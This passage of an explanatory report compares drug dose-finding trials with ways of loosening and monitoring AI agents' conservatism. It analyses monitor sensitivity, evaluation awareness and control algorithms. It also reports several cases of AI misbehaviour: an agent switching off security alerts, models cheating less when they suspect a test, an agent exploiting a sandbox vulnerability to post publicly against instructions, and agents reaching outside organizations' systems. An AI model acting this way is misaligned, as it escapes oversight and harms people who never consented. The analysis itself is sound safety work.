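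*Dose-finding designs using a novel quasi-continuous endpoint for multiple toxicities* (Ezzalfani, Zohar and colleagues, 2013) combines all of a patient's side effects into one score. Each type and grade of side effect has a weight for its clinical importance, and the score is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A patient with two side effects weighted 0.6 and 0.8 scores 1. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* extends the TITE-CRM to track the time to a first moderate side effect as well as to a first DLT.

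Braun reports that using data on milder grades of toxicity has so far done little to improve the choice of maximum tolerated dose. That may be because dose-limiting toxicities are already common at the doses that matter in cancer trials. The company has more to gain from data on milder harms, since it hopes the most serious harm will never occur.

A near-miss could serve as the milder grade of a catastrophe. Suppose a permission check is meant to stop the agent from deleting a live backup, and the company has shown that the check fails in at most 1 in 100 attempts. In 3,000 runs the agent makes six attempts, all blocked. The absence of catastrophes alone supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 runs. But with six attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attempt rate is about 0.4 per cent of runs. If at most 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, the catastrophe rate is below about 1 in 25,000 runs.

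This calculation assumes that the ratio of 1 catastrophe per 100 attempts also holds at looser settings, but a looser agent may try things that the check handles badly. It could then make fewer blocked attempts and more successful ones, so the near-miss count would fall as the danger rose. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe comes through the same route as the near-misses. An agent that ruins the backups by running the ordinary backup job on corrupted data never triggers the check, so a log free of blocked deletions is no evidence against that kind of loss.

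OpenAI already grades the behaviour of its internal coding agents by severity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Nobody has established how many moderate alerts to expect for each case of scheming, so the moderate count cannot yet be used in the same way as the six blocked deletions.

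### Harms that the monitor misses

A monitor that catches only some harms weakens the evidence from quiet runs. If the true harm rate is p and the monitor catches a fraction s of harms, it records one with probability sp per run. The 3/n rule therefore limits sp instead of p, and the upper bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

| Share of harms the monitor catches | Upper bound after 30,000 runs with none recorded | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Actual harms expected in those runs if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
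|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 60,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 3 million | 300 |

The formula has the same form as the one for late harm, but w rises towards 1 over time, while s stays the same unless somebody improves the monitor. The last column shows how much harm a poor monitor can miss. With s at 1 per cent, the company could cause 100 harms and still have a 37 per cent chance of recording none.

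Victims may not notice harm either. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real organizations' systems. SC Media reports that two of the affected organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. A company relying on outside complaints would have missed those two.

The company can estimate s by planting harmless faults and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags all of 100, the company can be 95 per cent confident that s is above 97 per cent, at least for faults like the planted ones. OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with problems that employees had reported separately. The monitor had flagged all of those problems and found others. This is good evidence that the monitor catches problems a person would notice, but both the employees and the monitor might miss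 a subtle problem.

The agent's own actions can also lower s. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI case in which a user asked an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the request covered monitoring notices too. If loosening makes such actions more likely, the monitor gets worse just as the company starts to depend on it more. The agent should therefore have no control over its own monitor, for the same reason it should have no access to the backups.

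### Models that recognize a test

Patients know they are in a trial, but the drug's chemistry is the same there as in later use. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may act differently as a result.

Models can become more aware of tests during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of its training. It also cites a 2026 post for the AI-testing organization Apollo Research, in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported that, during training meant only to improve its capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested or graded. Newer models also seem to recognize tests more easily. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from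 tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported similar abilities in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

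These scores measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether the answer changes its behaviour. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning is not enough to tell either, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when told they are being tested or watched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the prompt also told them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *AI models can answer differently when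 told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes a larger experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. What they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than knowing they were being tested. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those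 that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and six models is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer.

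A model can cause harm when it wrongly believes it is in a test. SC Media describes an OpenAI model that attacked a real website while believing it was still inside an exercise. This happened because the fictional target's name matched a real domain and the test environment, which should have been isolated, could reach the internet.

A quiet trial lets the company bound only the harm rate during trials. If the agent causes harm r times as often in a trial as in ordinary use, the bound on the ordinary rate after n quiet runs is 3/(rn), the same form as for a poor monitor. Fable 5.2's cheating rates would make r about 0.2. If r is zero, quiet runs provide no information about the ordinary rate, however many there are. The company can measure the monitor's sensitivity, s, by planting faults, but to measure r it would need to know the harm rate in ordinary use, which the trial was meant to estimate.

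An ideal quantilizer is less exposed to this problem. Its 1/q cap is relative to the engineers in the same situation, so it holds whether or not that situation is a test. The company can still rely on the engineers' own logs if the agent draws on what they actually did rather than on a learned model that behaves differently in tests. But even with the step bound, the company can't safely assume that a harm rate measured in a trial will hold in ordinary use.

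### Interpretability, realistic tests and monitored deployment

Interpretability researchers can counter concealment by looking inside a model for signs that it regards its situation as a test, even when it doesn't mention one. Anthropic found such signs, connected to a choice the model made, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

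Researchers can also suppress the internal signal and check whether the model misbehaves more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one such signal moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing others had much less effect. This gives a rough estimate of how much an ordinary test understates the problem, but its accuracy depends on which signal the researchers choose. Outsiders usually can't use this method because the leading companies don't give them access to their models' internals. It also doesn't help with harm that appears late or that the monitor can't detect.

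More realistic tests also address concealment, because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a simulation in which models showed about as much evaluation awareness as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. The simulation also predicted later misbehaviour better than simpler methods did, for the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The UK AI Security Institute says that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the Institute's own tests might not catch this. In November 2026 an outside group, Transluce, announced a six-week pilot inside OpenAI to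 assess how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Monitored deployment is the only one of these remedies that also helps with delayed harm. The company loosens the agent's conservatism on a few real clusters, records every action and keeps watching for as long as damage might take to appear. Since this is real work, the agent has no separate trial to recognize. The monitoring has to continue after the last loosening step, because an agent that behaves well only when it expects monitoring could behave differently once the monitoring stops. Harm can still be missed if the monitor fails to record it.

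Monitored deployment also exposes real customers to the harm that the monitoring is meant to detect. OpenAI's monitor reviews conversations after they happen, although SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. Only a check before the action would be in time to prevent a harm such as losing the main disks and the backups together.

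## Algorithms that adjust AI conservatism from observed harm

In monitored deployment, the company's staff could review each batch of runs and choose the agent's next setting themselves, as investigators choose the next dose after each cohort. Two algorithms published in 2026 make that choice automatically. Calibrated Collective Oversight changes an agent's conservatism after every run, depending on whether the run caused harm. Conformal Policy Control uses records of a safe policy to determine how far a new policy may depart from it. Both derive from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives a model's predictions a guaranteed error rate with few assumptions about the data.

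### A penalty that changes after every run

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, want weak but trustworthy overseers to restrain a stronger agent. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One candidate is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or handing the job to a person. The overseers, which can be smaller models or simple heuristics, then score every candidate. The penalty for action a adds up the differences between its scores and those of the default, $a_0$:

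$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, so λ sets how conservative the agent is, as μ does in an impact penalty. The formula adapts the earlier measure that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a list of other goals. Here any numerical score can replace those goals, so designers don't have to calculate what the agent could achieve on each one.

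Suppose the server agent has three options and two overseers, one scoring safety and the other scoring whether the action is necessary.

| Action | Utility | Safety score | Necessity score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the job to an engineer (default) | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Restart a stuck service | 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Delete the backups | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The agent hands the job over if λ is 2 or more, restarts the service if λ is between 0.2 and 2, and deletes the backups if λ is below 0.2. The penalty applies to any difference from the default, even when the overseers rate the action much better.

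After each run, the company records a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harm and 0 for a quiet run. It then updates λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha).$$

Here α is the harm rate the company will tolerate and η sets the step size. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues published in 2024 as a way to adjust any decision rule with a single conservatism parameter. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harm raises λ by 0.285 and each run without observed harm lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen such runs cancel one harm.

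If the server agent starts at λ = 2.3 and faces the same three options every time, it hands over the first 20 or so jobs, then restarts the service for about 120 runs as λ keeps falling. Once λ drops below 0.2, the agent deletes the backups. If the company counts that as a harm, λ rises by 0.285 and the agent goes back to restarting the service. After 19 runs without a harm, λ is below 0.2 again and the agent deletes the backups. The harm rate settles at one run in 20, the 5 per cent that the company said it would tolerate.

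Any λ between 0.2 and 2 would have given the company a useful agent that did no harm, but the rule keeps lowering λ past this range until it has used up the harm that α allows. The company could prevent this by setting a floor for λ at the point where the agent already does its job well enough, but it would have to find that point by some other means.

### How many harms the rule allows

The method comes with a guarantee, provided that the default action never causes harm and every other action differs from the default in at least one overseer's score. If the numbers of possible situations and actions are also finite, there is some value $\bar\lambda$ at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so the agent always chooses the default. In the server example, $\bar\lambda$ is 2.

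The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Each harm raises λ by η(1 − α) and each quiet run lowers it by ηα, so the number of harms in n runs equals αn plus the total change in λ divided by η. Above $\bar\lambda$ the agent does no harm and λ can only fall. It therefore never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$, provided it does not start higher. For a starting value of $\lambda_0$, this gives

$$\text{harms in } n \text{ runs} \;\le\; \alpha n + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta} + 1.$$

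With 300 runs and $\bar\lambda = 2$, an agent that starts at λ = 0 can cause at most 22 harms, while one that starts at λ = 2.3 can cause at most 15. Following the usual advice to start at a low dose, which here means a high λ, therefore lowers the maximum by seven harms. Dividing the maximum by the number of runs, n, gives Overman and Bayati's bound on the harm rate, whose excess over α shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

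The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces. It also doesn't require harm to rise steadily as λ falls. Harm can jump or dip, as long as it disappears when λ is high enough. A 3+3 or CRM trial has no comparable protection when toxicity doesn't rise steadily with dose.

The assumption that the default is harmless is more likely to fail. Suppose nobody is free to take over the jobs the agent hands back, and 6 per cent of those jobs end in an outage. With α at 5 per cent, λ drifts upwards indefinitely, so the agent never leaves the default and the outages continue.

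Poor overseers cause a different problem. If they score deleting the backups the same as the default, the penalty is zero and no value of λ prevents the deletion. If they score it only slightly worse, λ has to be very high. Overman and Bayati show that harm stops once λ reaches the agent's largest gain in utility divided by the smallest penalty on any harmful action. In the server example this threshold is 3/6 = 0.5. If the penalty for deleting the backups were 0.1, the threshold would be 30, and an agent that started at λ = 0 could cause 106 harms before λ reached it.

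### Late and unreliable reports of harm

The basic rule requires the company to know immediately and with certainty whether a run caused harm. If reports of harm can arrive up to D runs late, the limit on the number of harms rises by D, because in the worst case the agent causes harm in every run until the first report arrives. At 300 runs a month on one cluster, a one-month delay could mean 300 extra harms. Over many years of runs, this adds little to the average rate, but that many harms in the first month could put the company out of business.

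The delayed version changes λ only when a run's outcome is final. Unlike the TITE-CRM, it does not count a run that has shown no harm so far as partial evidence of safety, so it is less likely to loosen too early. But it needs a known maximum delay before harm appears, and the harm from a deleted backup has no such limit.

Errors in the reports matter less if they average out to zero. With probability 1 − δ, they then add at most

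$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

to the bound on the harm rate, where σ measures the typical size of an error. For σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 7 percentage points after 300 runs and 0.7 points after 30,000.

A monitor that misses harms makes errors in only one direction, so they don't average out. For such errors, Overman and Bayati's bound on the harm rate includes the largest possible error as a term that never shrinks. Since a monitor can miss a whole harm, that term is 1 and the bound is useless. But the rule holds the recorded harm rate near α, so if the monitor catches a fraction s of harms, the true rate can settle near α/s. With α at 5 per cent and a monitor that catches half of harms, the agent would cause harm in about 10 per cent of runs while the company recorded harm in 5 per cent.

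### Tests on coding tasks and text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches: a thorough one, a medium one and a minimal one, which served as the default. In about half the problems, the researchers secretly told the agent to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch with access to only four randomly chosen files from the project.

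The last column of the table below gives the expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the thorough and minimal patches, with the odds set to produce the same share of flawed patches. Overman and Bayati do not make this comparison.

| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved | Problems solved by random choice at the same flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
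| α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No restraint | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate follows the target closely. But at α = 0.05, the company would solve seven more problems than with the default while accepting 15 flawed patches, a trade few companies would want. (A patch that passes the project's tests counts as solving the problem, even if it contains a planted flaw.) The overseers also added little, since random choice would have solved only two or three fewer problems out of 300 at the same flaw rate.

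The close match between targets and results is therefore more evidence that the update rule works than that the overseers judge well. The rule adjusts λ until harms occur at the target rate, however well or badly the overseers judge. When Overman and Bayati repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and a target of 5 per cent, the flaw rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer and 4.7 per cent with ten. Better overseers should mainly let the agent do more useful work at the same harm rate.

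The rule works best when conditions change. In one experiment, the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 per cent after 100 problems and fell back after 200. The target flaw rate was 5 per cent, and the actual rate was 6.7 per cent in the first stage, 6.1 in the second and 3.8 in the third. Under another method, which had overseers vote and adjusted the pass mark using all past results, the flaw rate rose to 18.2 per cent in the second stage. A CRM trial could have the same weakness, because it gives old results as much weight as new ones.

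The other main test used text adventure games in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting people. The researchers counted only violations beyond those that the least harmful available choice would have involved. In one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent without restraint and 6.2 per cent with a target of 5 per cent. The average reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5, compared with 35.0 for an agent that always made the least harmful choice. With a target of 15 per cent, the violation rate was 12.7 per cent and the average reward was 55.5, about the same as without restraint. In a second game, the violation rate was 30.0 per cent without restraint and 6.1 per cent with a target of 5 per cent.

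These runs began at λ = 0, with no restraint, which is the opposite of how a Phase I trial begins. Overman and Bayati suggest that the rate of 6.2 per cent overshot its target because 100 moves were too few for the effect of the starting value to fade. Starting there was acceptable because the victims were fictional. A company with real customers should begin with a high λ and accept some wasted runs.

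In the coding test, the researchers had planted the flaws themselves, so the rule received immediate feedback on whether it had chosen one. A company might discover a flaw months later or never. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable reports of harm are often sparse in practice, and that their test cannot replace measurements after deployment.

### Rare catastrophes

Overman and Bayati say that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend also monitoring each action. In the server example, if the company lowers α to 1 in 10,000, each quiet run lowers λ by only 0.00003. λ then takes about 70,000 runs to fall from 2.3 to 0.2, at which point the agent deletes the backups as before. A smaller α delays the first catastrophe but does not prevent it, because λ can rise only after a harm.

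### Exploring outward from a known safe dose

Safe Bayesian optimization, an older method, aims to keep every trial within a safety limit. Sui and colleagues introduced a version in 2015. The algorithm searches for the setting with the greatest benefit. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and tests only settings that it can show are safe with high probability.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study a similar problem and present it as a dosing trial. A scientist has several drugs, knows a safe low dose of each, and wants to find the most effective drug without ever giving an unsafe dose. In the more general of their two versions, side effects rise with the dose, and the scientist knows the maximum rate at which they can rise. Suppose the limit on a side-effect score is 10, the score at the current dose is reliably below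 6, and each extra milligram can add at most 1 point. Then an increase of up to 4 milligrams is safe. After measuring the score at the new dose, the scientist can calculate the next safe increase.

This is dose escalation with a guarantee for every step, which ordinary Phase I designs lack. Wang and colleagues note that earlier bandit methods for Phase I trials let the algorithm test any dose at any time without penalty. Their guarantee depends on knowing the maximum rate at which harm increases with dose. A quantilizer's step bound gives the company such a limit for its agent, but an impact penalty has no similar limit, and harm can jump.

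### Capping a new policy against a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid assumptions about how actions lead to harm. They presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose harm rate is within the company's limit, and an optimized policy π, which someone has trained for a high score and whose harm rate nobody knows. The method blends the two with a likelihood-ratio cap c (Prinster and colleagues call it β):

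$$\pi_c(a) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a),\; c\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

At the smallest useful c, this is the safe policy. As c grows, it becomes the optimized one.

Suppose that engineers do harmless routine work in 89 per cent of runs, botch a change and cause an outage in 10 per cent, and lose data by deleting backups in 1 per cent. The optimized agent rarely botches a change but deletes backups in 40 per cent of runs. (These rates are unrealistically high, to keep the numbers readable.)

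| Policy | Routine work | Botched changes | Backup deletions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy (c = 0.1) | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| c = 1 | 96.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| c = 5 | 90.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| c = 10 | 84.3% | 1.4% | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Optimized policy (c = 40) | 59% | 1% | 40% | 41% |

At c = 5, backup deletion is 7.7 times as common as among the engineers, not five times, because the capped probabilities add up to only 0.65 and the formula scales them up to total 1. A quantilizer is also a capped policy, but its limit is exactly 1/q.

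The company can use the capped policy without retraining. The agent draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the cap. At c = 5, it would accept a backup deletion one time in eight and otherwise draw again. The company can therefore use the same two policies for cautious and bold customers and change only the cap.

As the cap steadily loosens, total harm in the table falls from 11 to 3.3 per cent and then rises to 41 per cent. Each action's harm stays the same, but loosening the cap makes some harmful actions rarer and others more common. Conformal risk control, which this method directly builds on, works only if harm moves in one direction. It searches from the most aggressive setting downwards and stops at the first one that passes. If harm can go up and down, a single lucky estimate at an aggressive setting may end the search too early.

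Prinster and colleagues search in the other direction, starting near the safe policy and raising the cap in steps. They stop before the first value whose estimated harm exceeds the limit, even if a larger cap might pass. In the example, the search would fail immediately if the limit were 10 per cent, because the engineers already cause harm in 11 per cent of runs. The agent could then never reach the much safer setting of c = 1. BOIN had the same problem with a harmful starting point.

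### Choosing the cap from old records

The company can estimate the harm rate at each cap without running the agent at any of them. It knows how often the engineers took each action and how often the capped policy would take it, so it can weight each logged run by the second probability divided by the first. If the capped policy would delete backups 7.7 times as often as the engineers, each logged deletion counts 7.7 times. The weighted share of harmful runs is the estimated harm rate at that cap.

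To be cautious, the method adds one imaginary run, which it assumes to be as harmful as possible and to which it gives the largest weight that any action could have. If $w_i$ is the weight of logged run i, $\ell_i$ is its loss between 0 and 1, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}.$$

Suppose the log holds 1,000 runs with actions in exactly the engineers' usual proportions, and the company will accept a harm rate of 12 per cent. At c = 5 the estimated harm rate is 9.9 per cent, slightly above the true rate of 9.2 but still below the limit, so the search continues. It ends at a cap of about 6.4, whereas a company that knew the true harm rates could set the cap at about 7.0. With only 100 runs in the same proportions, the imaginary run would matter more and the search would end at about 3.5, so a company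 with fewer records automatically gets a more cautious agent.

The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is roughly the average proportional change in the chosen cap when one run in the data is exchanged for another. In the example, replacing one of the ten logged deletions with routine work would raise the cap from 6.4 to about 7.05, a change of 10 per cent. Exchanging one routine run for another would change nothing. If ε averages 1 per cent, the 12 per cent limit becomes a guarantee of about 12.9 per cent.

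This guarantee holds on average over all the logs that the company might have collected, so a cap calculated from one unusually quiet log may not keep to the limit. It also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all the past policies as one mixture.

Reweighting works only if an action in the log would have the same consequences when the new agent takes it. Engineers who delete one old backup a month may do no damage, because other copies remain. An agent that deletes backups 7.7 times as often may run out of copies, even though every deletion in the log was harmless. Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same and recommend recalibrating if the mix of situations changes, but in this example the agent itself would change the environment.

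For rare catastrophes, the imaginary run sets a minimum log size. Even at the safe policy, where every weight is 1, n harmless runs give an estimate of 1/(n + 1), so the company needs 9,999 of them to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. (The 3/n rule requires 30,000 because it uses 95 per cent confidence instead of an average.) If the new agent can make some action 7.7 times as likely, the company needs about 77,000. As with a quantilizer, the engineers' existing logs can supply these runs.

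### Experiments with capped policies

The first of the three main experiments tests the safe-to-aggressive search but not the capped policy. Prinster and colleagues used the search to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, aiming to keep the share of remaining claims that were false at or below a target. A stricter filter can raise or lower this share. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from 33 to 50 per cent. Across 25 random divisions of the data, the method kept the average false share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

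In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which data to learn from next in three prediction problems: the movements of a robot arm, the noise of an aircraft wing and people's use of healthcare. The researchers marked some data as off limits and set a target violation rate of 20 per cent. The capped policy kept to that rate while its prediction errors fell. In some cases it ended with smaller errors than the uncapped policy.

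The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80 per cent. Capped policies kept that share under control and still found better sequences over time. Policies with caps above 60 per cent did slightly better than the uncapped policy, probably because they wasted fewer attempts on invalid designs.

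Prinster and colleagues also tested the capped version against a standard form of constrained Bayesian optimization, with a limit of 40 per cent. The capped version stayed well below the limit, while the standard version exceeded it at all three sampling settings they tried. Rewards were similar or slightly better with the cap.

These results are encouraging for companies that want to explore without wasting effort. The tolerated failure rates ran from 20 to over 60 per cent, comparable to or higher than the target toxicity rates of cancer trials, and a failure produced only a useless data point or an invalid string of symbols. The results therefore provide little evidence about harms that a company could accept only once in 10,000 runs.

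### Which trial designs they resemble

Like the 3+3, Calibrated Collective Oversight is a fixed rule that anyone can apply by hand, with no model of how harm depends on the setting. But a 3+3 trial ends when a dose proves too toxic, whereas this rule starts loosening again after the next stretch without harm. It is closer to the up-and-down design that Oron and Hoff compared with the CRM. Overman and Bayati's rule also tightens after every harm, but its steps are unequal, so nineteen small loosening steps balance one large tightening step. An up-and-down trial also keeps returning to doses that cause DLTs, but it stops after a planned number of patients, and the investigators then choose a dose. A company using Calibrated Collective Oversight would have to add its own stopping point and final choice of setting.

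Conformal Policy Control is closer to the CRM. It uses all the results to estimate the harm at every setting, including untried ones, and picks the loosest one that meets the target. It also searches upward from the safe end, like escalation with overdose control. After the first round, it can add results from its earlier capped policies to the engineers' records, much as a CRM trial adds data from each new cohort.

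In the first round, however, the method resembles neither design, because it doesn't escalate. The company could go from the engineers' behaviour to a cap of 6.4 without trying anything in between. To do this with a drug, an investigator would have to estimate the toxicity of a high dose from patients who had received only the lowest one. The CRM can make that estimate only by assuming a dose-toxicity curve. Prinster and colleagues can estimate the new agent's harm from the engineers' behaviour because the agent chooses from the same actions, in different proportions that the company can calculate.

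## Patients and AI deployments as test subjects

Like Conformal Policy Control, Phase I designs work only if their assumptions about the data hold. Investigators treat patients' reactions as independent, and they expect a DLT to harm only the patient who has it. They keep the drug the same throughout the trial, and they assume that each patient gets the assigned dose and no more. AI deployments can violate all of these assumptions, and OpenAI reported examples of each violation in 2026.

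### Copies of one agent share their faults

The company's server clusters are less independent of one another than patients are, because they all run copies of one agent with identical faults. Patients' bodies differ, but patients are never perfectly independent either. They may attend the same hospital or receive the same bad batch of a drug, and all six men who took TGN1412 reacted to it.

The 3/n rule would still hold with identical faults if the company picked its test jobs at random from all the work the agent will ever do. A job that triggers a fault would then be as likely to turn up in the test as later, so 1,000 runs without harm would put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the harm rate. In practice the test jobs come from the same month and the same few clusters. If a fault appears only when a security certificate expires in December, a thousand runs in June won't reveal it.

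Statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs, then n runs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 runs count as about 91, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.3 to about 3.3 per cent. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it is large for a rare harm. If one run in 1,000 causes harm on average, it means that a harm in one run raises the chance of harm in any other run from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

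| Correlation | 1,000 quiet runs count as | Upper bound on the harm rate | 100,000 quiet runs count as | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.6% | 990 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3.3% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% | 10 | 26% |

Extra runs soon stop helping, because the effective number of runs never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company needs a correlation below 1 in 30,000. At half that correlation, it would need 60,000 quiet runs instead of the 30,000 needed if runs were uncorrelated.

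The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when the count is zero. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated outcomes, a count of zero in 1,000 runs with a correlation of 0.01 gives a bound of about 1.3 per cent, compared with the formula's 3.3 per cent. The bound also keeps falling as such runs accumulate, but very slowly. After a million, it is about 0.33 per cent, still slightly higher than the bound from 1,000 independent runs.

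The company can reduce the correlation by spreading its test over more clusters, kinds of job and times of year. It can't measure the correlation if its record contains no harms to compare. It could measure how strongly ordinary outages cluster and hope that catastrophes cluster similarly.

Copies of an agent may also influence each other. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments in the autumn of 2026, and the agents found ways to communicate across the boundaries that were supposed to isolate them. Patients on the same ward can also talk to each other, but talking doesn't spread side effects such as a low platelet count.

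### Harm to people outside the test

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) harms a patient who agreed to take part after investigators explained the risks and an ethics committee approved the plan. If the dose is too high, the investigators can lower it for the next patient.

An AI agent under test can affect people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then submitted its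 entry.

OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was evaluating. So one laboratory's containment failure changed the result of another company's test. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. If the model had posted customers' passwords, making it more conservative the next day would not have helped those customers.

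Other tests in 2026 caused clearer damage. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

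Medical treatments can also harm people who never received them. The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine, for example, can spread to others and very rarely paralyses one of them. But health authorities know roughly how often this happens and can weigh that risk against the harm from polio itself. OpenAI's agents reached organizations that nobody had listed as possible subjects, so nobody could have asked those organizations for consent or estimated the risk to them beforehand.

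The company with the server agent can explain the trial to its own customers, offer them a discount and let them refuse. It can't do the same for strangers whose systems the agent might reach, so its customers' consent won't mean much until it contains the agent.

### Who can stop the test

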